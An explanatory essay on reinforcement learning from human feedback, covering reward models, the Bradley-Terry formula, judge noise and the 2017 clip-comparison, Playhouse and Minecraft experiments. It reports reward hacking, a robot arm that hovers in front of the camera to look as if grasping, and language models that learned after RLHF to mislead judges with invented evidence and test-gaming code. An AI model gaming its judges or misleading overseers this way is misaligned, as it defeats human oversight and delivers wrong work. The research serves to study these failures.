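# Training AI agents on open-ended human feedback, and what happens when a crowd sets the objective

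## How human judgement can take the place of a fixed reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error to earn a high score. Normally an engineer writes the scoring rule before training starts. That works for chess, where the rules already define a win, but nobody knows how to write such a rule for much of what people would like a robot or a chatbot to do. Researchers have therefore long looked for ways to train systems on people's judgements of their behaviour instead. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it is now a standard part of how companies train chatbots. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as having people define the objective and refine it during training, instead of an engineer specifying it in advance.

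The judgements may come from a few paid judges who follow a research team's instructions, from the users of a product, or from an online audience taking part for fun. In the last two cases a crowd sets the objective, and it can include people who want incompatible things or who would enjoy seeing the system misbehave.

### The learning loop, and a cup of tea

A robot arm putting a cup of tea down near someone working at a desk is an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in an environment. At each moment it receives a description of the situation, called the state, which includes camera images, joint angles and the position of the cup. A rule called the policy, usually a neural network, takes in the state and puts out an action, such as a small change to each motor. The environment then moves to a new state, in which the cup is two centimetres lower and the person has reached for a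 pen. A reward function, a formula that an engineer fixed before training, turns the state and action into a number, the reward. The cycle repeats until the cup is on the desk. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to a high total reward more likely.

The total is a weighted sum, because later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward h steps into the attempt is multiplied by γ^h. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps in counts for about 35% of its original value.

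Suppose an engineer is writing a reward function for a robot arm that places a cup of tea on someone's desk. A first version might give one point if the cup ends up within 20 centimetres of the person's hand, but a policy can earn that point by slamming the cup down on the keyboard. The engineer then subtracts points for spilled tea and for force, and adds a term for distance from electronics. Now the arm could take a full minute to creep across the desk, or swing the hot cup past the person's face. The right spot for the cup also depends on whether the person is left-handed, on the phone, or about to unroll a drawing. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that in many real problems writing a valid reward function is as hard as solving the task itself, and that a true reward function may not exist where the result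 is a matter of taste.

Reward hacking is when an agent scores well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. It often starts when engineers add smaller rewards for things that usually accompany success. They do this because if only the finished job earned a reward, early attempts would all score zero and the algorithm would have nothing to learn from. An agent can then collect the small rewards and never finish the job. Kaufmann and colleagues also mention agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

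A person watching the arm can often see at a glance that an attempt went badly, even if she could never have written down why. The obvious move is to let her hand out the reward directly, but this is rarely practical. Training may take a very large number of attempts, the algorithm would have to wait for her each time, and people find it hard to give consistent numbers to individual motor movements. So RLHF in its most common form puts a second neural network, the reward model, between the person and the agent:

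- The agent makes some attempts, and the system stores recordings of them.
- People judge a sample of the recordings.
- The reward model learns to predict those judgements.
- The policy trains against the reward model's scores, with no human present.
- Recordings of the new behaviour go back to the judges, and the cycle starts again.

People need to keep giving judgements as the policy changes, because it starts to produce behaviour that nobody has judged, and the reward model's predictions are least reliable there. Since people can judge only a limited number of recordings, engineers also try to choose the most useful ones. One method is to train several reward models and show people the recordings on which the models' predictions differ most.

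### What "open-ended" means

"Open-ended feedback" can mean judgements on a task with no fixed measure of success, such as whether a robot arm put a cup in a considerate place or whether a poem is any good. It can also mean feedback that people may give in any form and at any time. *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) describes many systems of the second kind, in which people speak to the agent mid-task, click a button or take the controls of a car while it is still learning to drive.

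A task can be open-ended without the feedback being open-ended, and vice versa. Writing a poem is an open-ended task, but a judge who can only click on the better of two poems gives very limited feedback. A supervisor who can shout or grab the wheel to keep a car in its lane can give feedback in many ways, even though a formula could score lane-keeping quite well.

In the cases that follow, open-ended training means training in which the tasks or the standard of success are not all fixed in advance. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines "open-ended" more strictly. Under its definition, a system is open-ended for a given observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable. The output is novel if there is always something further on that the observer will find harder to predict, and learnable if seeing more of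 the past makes the future easier to predict. Static on a television fails the test because once the observer has learned that the picture is random, there is nothing left to learn. A tea-serving robot could go through a year of open-ended training, learning from its owner's comments, without ever doing anything that meets the stricter definition.

### The forms feedback takes

Ratings are the simplest form of feedback. A person watches one attempt and scores it, for example four out of five. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes training the reward model to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and that score. Ratings have no fixed standard, so two judges can score the same attempt differently, and the same judge may get stricter as the robot improves.

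In a preference comparison, a person sees two attempts and picks the better one. Each attempt gives the person a reference point for judging the other, and people generally find this easier than scoring one attempt alone. Comparisons therefore became the most common form of feedback, both in work where judges compare short video clips and in chatbot training. However, each choice provides at most one bit of information and doesn't record the reason for it. If the better attempts in the sample happened to involve a blue cup, the reward model may learn to score blue cups highly.

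A correction such as "Not on my papers" carries more information, because it identifies the fault and rules out a whole class of future mistakes. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) gives the example of a judge who objects to jokes that target particular professions, and notes that a language model can generalise from that single complaint. Turning words into a training signal takes an extra step, though. Some researchers extract a positive or negative sentiment from the sentence, and others have a language model rewrite the code of a reward function in response. A physical correction is easier to use, because if a person pushes a robot's arm onto a better path, engineers can treat the new path as preferred to the old one.

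All of these are explicit feedback, which people give on purpose. Implicit feedback is what a system infers from things people do for other reasons, such as when the person frowns or slides the cup ten centimetres to the left. These signals are plentiful and take no extra effort, and they can reflect preferences that she would never have put into words. But they are ambiguous, since she may have moved the cup because she disliked where it was or because she needed the space for a book.

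### What feedback can steer

The same comment can do quite different jobs depending on where engineers connect it to the loop.

Human feedback may steer exploration, which is the agent's choice of what to try. If a person points at an empty corner of the desk, a robot arm can make its next attempts there, while a separate reward is still used to score them. Bad advice mostly wastes time, because it doesn't change the goal.

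Human judgement may determine the reward, as in the RLHF loop. A mistaken judgement then does more damage, because there is no independent measure to check it against. If judges consistently prefer fast deliveries and overlook the drips, the policy will learn to deliver quickly even when that causes drips.

People may also decide which tasks the agent is given. Someone who asks a robot for the cup on the windowsill today and the biscuits tomorrow is choosing what it will practise, and so what it will become good at, even if she never rates an attempt. A crowd with this power can lead an agent to learn things its designers had not planned for. In practice, one remark often serves two of these purposes at once ("try the windowsill, that was better yesterday"), so understanding a system requires knowing which of them its engineers built it to use.

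### From comparisons to scores

A pile of "this one was better" votes is not yet a reward. Reinforcement learning needs a number for each piece of behaviour, and the standard tool for getting one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each option has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one option beating another depends on their scores:

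P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

If two attempts have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's score is higher by 1, A is preferred about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Training uses the formula in reverse, to work out the gap from judges' preferences. If judges prefer A over B in 60 of 100 cases, the implied gap is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41.

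Because every option sits on one scale, the votes also yield predictions for pairs nobody compared. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. Each gap is 1 on the scale, so the gap between A and C is 2, and A should beat C 88% of the time.

In RLHF, the score of a recorded attempt is the sum of the rewards the reward model assigns to its steps, discounted as before. Training adjusts the network to make the votes people cast as probable as possible under the formula. If the reward model scores two attempts equally and the judge picks A, the update raises A's score relative to B's. If A was already ahead by 3, its chance of being picked was already 95% under the formula, so the same vote moves the scores only about a tenth as much. A vote for B, being unexpected, would move them much more.

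Judges vary in care, and an extra factor β, which multiplies the gap in scores, can account for this. With a true gap of 1, a judge with a β of 3 picks the better attempt 95% of the time, one with a β of 0.5 does so 62% of the time, and one with a β of 0 chooses at random. Doubling β and halving all the scores gives exactly the same probabilities, so votes alone cannot determine β. Engineers also need some questions to which they already know the answers.

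Some error in human judgement is useful because, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, how often judges pick the worse option indicates how strong the preference is. A judge who never made mistakes would pick A over B every time, whether A was slightly or vastly better, so her votes would show that A was better but not by how much.

### Noise and disagreement

That reading of a split vote holds only if the judges were trying to answer the same question. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as unwanted variation that hides the true label of a piece of data, caused for example by a lapse of attention or a badly worded instruction. It distinguishes noise from disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience, which it argues researchers should record and study.

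Suppose eleven people vote on whether the robot spilled any tea, a question with a correct answer. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 92% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 rests on the same arithmetic. As long as each judge does better than a coin toss, adding judges brings the majority closer to certainty. But if each of the eleven is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time, which is a problem for any question that is systematically harder than it looks.

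Suppose we ask the same eleven people where they want the cup. Six want it within easy reach, and five want it well away from their papers. More votes won't make them agree, because none of them has made a mistake. Dietrich and Spiekermann write in *Jury Theorems* that the main assumption behind such theorems is that one alternative is objectively correct, which isn't true here.

When 70% of people choose A over B, the Bradley-Terry model infers a reward gap of about 0.85, whether everyone shares a goal and errs 30% of the time or 70% firmly want A and 30% firmly want B. Asking each person twice would distinguish these situations. A judge who picks the right answer 70% of the time, independently on each occasion, repeats her own answer only 58% of the time, while someone with a firm preference repeats it every time. Developers often can't check this because the standard practice is to keep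 only the majority's answer.

This seems to matter a good deal for chatbots. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined cases where people had disagreed about which of two chatbot answers was better. They traced most of these disagreements to vague requests or to differences in taste, such as how long an answer should be. Standard reward models still favoured one answer in these pairs about as strongly as in pairs where people agreed.

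Training can make the effect worse. The six-to-five split over the cup implies a score gap of only 0.18, but a policy that maximises the score will put the cup within reach every time, so the five who wanted it elsewhere never get what they preferred. Anyone who lets the public write an AI system's principles has to choose a rule for combining preferences like these, however much data they collect.

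Two complications blur the line. The first is that judges can share an error. If all eleven watch through the same camera and the spill is behind the cup, they will all miss it, and another hundred viewers of the same footage won't help. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in a working paper also titled *Jury Theorems*, argue that voters' independence and their competence are in fundamental tension. This could happen with paid judges if a common handbook made each of them better at the job but led them all to miss what its author missed. The second is that people often have no settled preference until somebody asks. Kaufmann and colleagues review psychological research in which the wording of a question, the order of the options and fatigue all change the answer. Someone who has never thought about where her cup should go may form a view while comparing the clips, and a differently designed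 screen might have led her to another one.

### Reward hacking with human judges, and oversight

Reward hacking can still happen when people determine the reward, because the reward model only approximates what they want. An agent can exploit the model's errors as readily as those of a handwritten formula. It can also exploit the judges' errors by producing behaviour that looks good to them but isn't. Kaufmann and colleagues also mention a concern in the research literature that training may reward an agent for influencing its human teachers to give feedback that is easier to satisfy.

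The main safeguard is oversight, the ability of people to see what an agent is learning and to correct it. Feedback only lets people correct the agent. To see what it is learning, they need information from the agent, and Metz and colleagues note that this information has to be both faithful and comprehensible, two aims that conflict. A complete log of motor commands is accurate but useless to the person at the desk, while a summary such as "The arm now avoids your papers" is readable but leaves almost everything out. A separate reward model helps somewhat, since engineers can test it on recordings before any policy trains against it. But someone whose robot learns from where she moves her cup each morning may be changing its objective every day without knowing it, and she has no oversight of that objective unless somebody shows her the result.

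## Judges who compare video clips: the 2017 experiments and how agents fooled their judges

By 2017 researchers had spent years training agents on human ratings and rankings, but mostly on small problems. An agent learning a video game could need thousands of hours of play, too many for people to watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people judge less than 1% of what the agent did and used a reward model to score the rest. The team worked mainly at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, and chatbot developers later adopted the same basic method.

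### How the loop ran

The agents controlled either simulated robots or characters in old Atari games. The stages of the RLHF loop ran at the same time. While the policy trained, people compared pairs of one- to two-second clips, and the reward model learned from their answers.

Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They chose the left or right clip, called a tie, or pressed a key for "can't tell", and took three to five seconds on average. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the system discarded the "can't tell" answers. Single frames were an inefficient use of the judges' time, because judges needed a moment to understand what was happening even when they saw very little.

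These judges had little say in the goal. The instructions for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, ranked movement to the right first and height second. Contractors on the Atari games had to play for five minutes and then received a list of good and very bad events, such as shooting an enemy ship or getting shot. If two contractors disagreed about a pair of clips, one of them had probably made a mistake.

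Christiano and colleagues fitted the reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, modified to assume a 10% chance that any given answer was random. They added this assumption because the plain formula implies that people almost never pick the worse clip when the other is much better, whereas a tired contractor can still press the wrong key. The change keeps the predicted chance of any choice between 5% and 95%, which limits how much a mistake on an easy pair can change the scores.

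The researchers started with ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and sent judges the pairs on which three reward models disagreed most. This helped on some tasks, but random pairs worked better on others. They also asked for more comparisons early in training. In the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons showed an untrained policy.

The researchers removed two cues that could have revealed the goal without human feedback. They blacked out the score in Atari games, because a neural network could in theory have read the reward from the screen. They also kept robot attempts running after the robot fell over, since ending them would have revealed that falling was bad.

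### Backflips and Atari games

The best-known result is a backflip, which Hopper learned from about 900 comparisons, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The comparisons provided at most 900 bits of information and took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a clumsier backflip. Their comparison of the two methods was informal, and they judged the backflip clips themselves, so they knew exactly what they were looking for.

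The team also tested the method on eight standard robot tasks that already had reward functions, so they could compare its agents with agents trained on the real reward. With 700 comparisons from human contractors, the method's agents came close. On one task, with a four-legged robot called Ant, the contractors' feedback produced better agents than feedback from a simulated judge that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. The team had asked the contractors to favour an upright robot, which turned out to be useful guidance.

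The Atari games were harder. The team collected 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven games. Agents trained on the simulated judge's answers matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning in Pong and the shooting game BeamRider. They improved a lot in Space Invaders and Breakout but never caught up. Human answers usually worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. In Q\*bert, however, agents trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow.

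In the racing game Enduro, however, the agent trained on human feedback beat the one trained on the game's own score. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggled because an agent that steers at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely earns points, whereas contractors gave credit for any progress towards passing one. When the researchers instead favoured clips in which the car kept level with the others, the agent learned to do so for much of the race after about 1,300 comparisons.

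Each result with human judges came from a single training run, so small differences mean little. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, a blog post about the same work, says the method did not work at all in Q\*bert and Breakout, which is harsher than the paper's account of Breakout. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), started agents off with recordings of people performing the task and collected comparisons during training.

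Cost was no longer much of an obstacle. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours of labour, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost roughly $25.

### What happens when feedback stops early

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score. It played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

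Early in training the agent plays almost at random, so most clips show clumsy play. The reward model can learn from them that missing the ball is bad, but it learns much less about how to win. As the policy improves, it starts to produce long rallies that no judge has seen, and the reward model has to extrapolate a score for them. If that score is too high, reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards more rallies, and no new comparisons correct the score because the judges have stopped comparing clips.

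Even if the reward model's guesses are too low as often as too high, the errors don't cancel out, because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores best. Suppose a thousand unjudged behaviours are all equally good, and the reward model's guesses about them are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the highest guess will be about 3.2 points too high, and training will favour the behaviour that received it.

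In this experiment a program supplied the answers and always preferred the clip with the higher true score, so human error played no part. The reward model was out of date, and fresh comparisons would have corrected it, because a judge shown a rally and a clip of the agent winning a point will pick the winning clip.

### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI also describes a robot trained to grasp an object. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding it.

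A flat picture shows little depth, so a hand hovering in front of an object can look much like a hand closed around it. If a few early attempts ended that way by chance, the judges would have taken them for successes. The reward model would then have learned to score that picture highly, and the policy would have learned to reproduce it. Hovering is presumably also much easier to learn than grasping, which requires closing the fingers in the right place. The agent could have learned to hover without modeling the judges or trying to deceive them.

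The reward model accurately predicted the judges' choices, but those choices were wrong. New comparisons would not have helped and could have made things worse. As with a spill hidden behind the cup, every new judge would have made the same mistake, and every vote would have reinforced that mistake in the reward model.

OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so judges could estimate depth. The fix was simple, but somebody first had to notice that the robot wasn't holding anything. It is less obvious what would help people judge a long argument or a computer program.

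### Language models that win over their judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same failure in text. They used two tasks where they could independently check whether the model was right. In one, a language model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem, and the researchers checked the program with hidden tests, an average of 34 per problem.

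For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on people's judgments of such arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the coding task. Instead, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check a program by running a couple of simple tests. This reward agreed with human judges almost as well as the judges agreed with each other.

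They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training signal | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after RLHF | Judges' overall error rate, before and after RLHF |
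|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on verdicts on arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Judges approved the trained models' work more often in all three settings, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share of correct answers barely changed. With the first reward model, the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

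The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it, so they had not become careless. But its programs were denser, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so the programmers gave up on reading the code and relied on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the hidden tests. The original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the hidden tests but failed the judge's first one. On the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but after RLHF the invented evidence was more convincing and the arguments no longer contradicted themselves halfway through.

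As a control, Wen and colleagues used the same training algorithm but rewarded models directly for correct answers. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled judges far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading behavior.

They also tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. A similar probe had detected flawed code almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. On the models that had become misleading as a side effect of RLHF, their probe did little better than guessing.

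### A dispute about the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) have since challenged the reading results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found in the original code that the reward models were never given the passage. The models had only the question, the two options and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The code also cut the passages given to the policy from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. The critics estimate that 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from the remaining text.

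A model in that position can't learn to answer correctly, so it can learn little except persuasion. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model picked the same letter about 98% of the time. They then switched to a newer model, gave both the policy and the reward model the whole passage, and had the policy state its argument before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared.

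That result also calls for caution, because the critics tested only the Chatbot Arena version of the reading task and did not repeat the study with human judges. When they brought back the shortened passages and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. Chandna and colleagues blame the reward hacking entirely on the missing information, but this run suggests that the change of model, or one of the smaller changes, contributed.

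Wen and colleagues reply to the critique in a version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They argue that common training software shortens inputs in the same way, and that withholding the passage imitates real judges, who have no time to check a long text. The second point has some merit, since most people need about 15 minutes to read a passage of 5,000 tokens and the human readers had three. But Wen and colleagues' paper presents its set-up as standard practice and doesn't mention that the reward model lacked the passage.

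The critique doesn't change the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these models, but it does undermine the claim that ordinary, competent RLHF would produce such models. The programming result looks more reliable. The experiment's code also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

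The dispute also has a lot in common with the grasping robot. A reward model without the passage lacks information it needs, much like a judge who can't see depth. Giving it the passage supplies that information, as OpenAI's white lines did for the judges.

### Asking people before the work starts

Most proposals for helping weak judges give them more information after an AI system has produced its output. Wen and colleagues list several, including breaking a task into smaller parts, generating test cases, having another model write a critique, and having two models debate. They note that few of these methods have been tested on subtle, misleading errors, where people most need help.

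In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) collect human judgements before the agent builds anything. They consider someone who asks an AI system to build a website but can't read code and hasn't thought through what the site should do. Their system turns the request into a tree of topics, such as core functions, business rules and visual design. It works through the tree one branch at a time, asking the user to pick or rank options or answer "don't care" or "don't know". After each topic, it summarises the answers and revises the remaining questions. It then writes a requirements document for a coding agent to work from.

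Zhou and colleagues needed a known user intention to measure whether the document matched what the user wanted. They had language models write a requirements document for each of 37 real websites and treated it as the user's true intention. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, played the user, with access to this target document and instructions to behave like a non-expert. A further model then checked what share of the target's requirements appeared in the finished document.

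| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free-form conversation | Question tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The question tree did best with all three models, but its margin varied widely. The abstract's headline gain of 54% is over free-form conversation on Gemini, where conversation did worse than asking no questions. Compared with the coding tool that asked no questions, the gain was about 19% on Gemini and under 4% on Claude.

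How well these numbers apply to people depends on how closely the simulated user resembles them. Zhou and colleagues compared it with human annotators on 272 questions. The annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, and on the questions where they agreed, DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer 68% of the time. That is respectable, but the simulated user starts with a complete description of what it wants. A real customer may form her view only while answering, which this simulation can't test.

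The researchers hired one real non-expert and supplied the requirements for the ten cases the person worked through. The documents moved closer to the target as the person answered more questions. In one published conversation, about a tool for monitoring how fast a website loads, the system asked how sensitive the alerts should be, what should count as slow and which regions to cover, and marked one option under each question as recommended. The person took the recommendation for the first two. This may well be sensible for someone with no opinion about server response times, but it means the model made those decisions and the person approved them.

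Zhou and colleagues also used the answers as a training signal. They penalised the questioning agent whenever a simulated user replied "don't care", treating that reply as a sign of a wasted question. The average score rose only from 0.527 to 0.536, and adding a reward based on the target document brought it to 0.559. With the penalty alone, scores fell slightly on business rules and on technical requirements such as security, two topics left out of the training. An agent can reduce "don't care" answers by asking better questions, but it can also do so by avoiding some important subjects that users find dull.

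They also warn that the system may amplify an early misunderstanding. Each answer shapes the questions that follow, so a wrong choice near the start can lead to a detailed, consistent description of a website the user never wanted. A user who needed this help because she couldn't judge the finished work may not notice the mistake.

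## Following any instruction in a virtual world: DeepMind's interactive agents and the Minecraft contests

The people who taught Hopper to do a backflip judged attempts at a single trick. A household robot would have to follow any request it was given, so its judges would have to score attempts at thousands of different tasks. At DeepMind, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) studied a simplified version of this problem in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their agent followed typed requests in a simulated house, and people made up the requests as they went along.

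### A house where people make up the tasks

The Playhouse is a video game with several rooms of furniture, toys and household objects, which the game rearranges for each five-minute episode. Two players move around in it. One, the setter, types a request or question, and the other, the solver, carries it out or answers. Some setters turned a general prompt, such as asking the other player to bring them something, into a specific request. Others could ask for anything broadly similar. One setter told the solver to knock a tennis ball off a stool so that it rolled near the clock.

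Nobody could write a reward function for all this, but the team couldn't start with human judgements either. An untrained agent wanders about and types nonsense, which gives judges nothing useful to score.

The first stage was imitation. The team's earlier paper, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), describes 2.94 years of recorded play between pairs of people, with nearly 780,000 different instructions. Training adjusted the policy to make the solver's recorded action at each moment more probable. This produces an agent that behaves roughly like a person, but the training weights every moment equally, so grasping the right object counts no more than standing still. The players were idle 69% of the time on average.

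### Marking progress and mistakes

People then gave requests to the imitation agent. In some episodes a second person watched, took over when the agent failed, and handed back control after finishing the task. Those recordings contained both the agent's mistake and the person's correction.

Annotators watched the recordings and marked moments when the solver made progress or went wrong. If the request was to put the orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck or entering the bedroom earned a positive mark, while picking up something else or knocking things over earned a negative one. The annotators made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. Most episodes had only one annotator, so there was usually no second opinion to help distinguish noise from disagreement. Google DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives the number of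 participants in the whole project only as "hundreds" and reports more than 25 years of interaction between them and the agents.

Abramson and colleagues compared two moments in the same episode, rather than asking judges to compare pairs of clips as Christiano and colleagues had done. Two episodes could involve different rooms and requests, and it's hard to say whether one agent fetched a duck better than another counted candles. Their reward model gives a score U to everything that has happened up to a given time. If an annotator made a positive mark between times t₁ and t₂, training treats the later moment as preferred in the Bradley-Terry formula, with U as the score. A negative mark reverses the preference. Training ignores pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them, and where there are no marks it discourages the score from changing.

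The agent's reward at each step is the change in the score, U(t+1) − U(t). Ignoring discounting, these rewards add up to the total change over the episode. So if the score falls when the agent drops the duck, the agent gains nothing extra by dropping it and picking it up again.

The reward model also had to learn that the same behaviour can be right for one request and wrong for another. In about a third of the training examples, the team deliberately created a mismatch by swapping in a different request or a different reply from the agent. The result was almost always a mistake, such as fetching a duck when the setter had asked for the colour of the sofa.

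In the last stage, the agent practised against the reward model while continuing to imitate human play. The system set up the house as it had been in a recorded episode and replayed the setter's words and movements, while the agent acted freely. This saved a lot of human time, but a recorded setter can't answer when the agent asks a question such as "The red ball or the white one?"

### What 93% of human success means

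For the final test, people gave the agent live requests, about 3.5 per episode, and judged whether it had succeeded. It succeeded 89% of the time, which Abramson and colleagues describe as 93% of the human success rate in one place and 92% in another. The human rate is how often people succeed when they play the solver, as Google DeepMind (2021) explained for an earlier version of the test. Dividing 89% by those figures gives a human rate of about 96% or 97%, so the agent failed roughly three times as often as people did.

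The 2021 agent, trained by imitation alone, had succeeded a little over 70% of the time, or 75% of the human rate. The two tests were separate and the later network was somewhat larger, so the difference is only a rough guide to what feedback added. A smaller experiment on building towers gives a cleaner comparison. The team collected feedback on the imitation agent, trained a new agent, and then repeated the process with feedback on the new one. Annotators judged recordings of the results:

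| Who built the tower | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Agent trained by imitation alone | 28% |
| Agent after one round of feedback | 57% |
| People | 61% |
| Agent after two rounds of feedback | 72% |

People did much worse here than in the live test, which shows how much "human performance" depends on the task. The setters chose the tasks in the live test, and *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), from the same team, notes that people tend to give weaker agents somewhat easier instructions. If that happened in the live test, the 93% slightly overstates the agent's ability, and the live results understate its improvement over imitation.

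Abramson and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by giving every agent the same 162 situations, taken from episodes in which setters had tried to challenge the agent. The agent trained on feedback again did significantly better than the imitation agents, including one with more than twice as many parameters. The researchers also trained an agent on handwritten rewards for six simple skills, such as counting and lifting. It did well on those six but poorly on the requests people had made up. This is good evidence that human judgements captured something the handwritten rewards missed.

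### Minecraft tasks without a score

In the MineRL BASALT contests, which began in 2021, outside teams worked on a similar problem in the game Minecraft. They had to build agents for four tasks, described in plain English with no reward function: find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, build a pen for a pair of farm animals, and build a village house in the style of its neighbours. The agents saw only the screen and acted through the keyboard and mouse. A programmer could write a check for water flowing down a cliff, but would find it hard to write one for whether the photograph was any good.

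*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset from the contests. It contains 13,928 videos of people doing the tasks, 361 hours in all, along with the keys they pressed. The dataset lists 95% of these attempts as successful, but that only means the player ended the attempt deliberately, without dying or running out of time.

It also contains 3,049 comparisons by 65 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. For each comparison, a worker watched recordings of two players attempting the same task, chose the better one or called a draw, explained the choice in writing, and answered more specific questions, such as which player seemed more human. TrueSkill, a rating system, converted the overall choices into scores. Like the Bradley-Terry model, it infers each score from wins and losses, but it also estimates the score's uncertainty.

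The dataset covers 17 players, including the top 13 teams from the 2022 contest. The two human experts, both co-authors of the paper, scored 2.43 and 2.17. The best entry, from a team called GoUp, scored 0.73, and the runner-up scored 0.13. A simple imitation agent scored −0.32 and a random agent scored −1.35. No entry beat the experts on any of the specific questions.

GoUp's agent made waterfalls at a rate closer to the human players', but it chose poor locations and took poor photographs. It looked for caves in sensible places but often failed to recognise one. The winning approach also relied heavily on its engineers, who broke each task into steps by hand and used image recognition to find the cave or other target. So the contest did not show that learning from human feedback was the best way to solve these tasks, at least with the methods of 2022.

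Later Minecraft results don't settle the matter, because many of them concern goals that a program can check. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap) describes an agent that learned to obtain diamonds purely from recorded data. That task is hard, but checking whether the agent has a diamond doesn't require a human judge.

### What each new task costs

The BASALT comparisons took 273 hours of work, or a little over five minutes each. The judges of two-second clips in 2017 needed three to five seconds, so a BASALT judgement took 60 to 100 times as long. Some of the extra time went on additional questions and written explanations, but judges also needed more than two seconds of video to tell whether a house matched its village. Demonstrations were time-consuming too, at 85 to 97 hours for each of the four tasks.

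In the Playhouse, the amount of new data the agent needed depended on the task. After its initial training, the 2021 agent needed less than 12 hours of human play to learn to lift a drum and name its colour, though it had never seen a drum before. It needed about one hour of examples to learn to clear a surface. It needed so little because it could already move, grasp and follow instructions, which it had learned from nearly three years of recorded play.

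Getting good at building towers took far more work. The two rounds of feedback used 55,000 and 66,000 episodes. At the usual five minutes each, that comes to about 10,000 hours of play, not counting the time people spent marking the recordings. The team didn't report how much worse the result would have been with less data, so the task may not have required all 10,000 hours. Still, nobody could collect that much data for every request a user might make.

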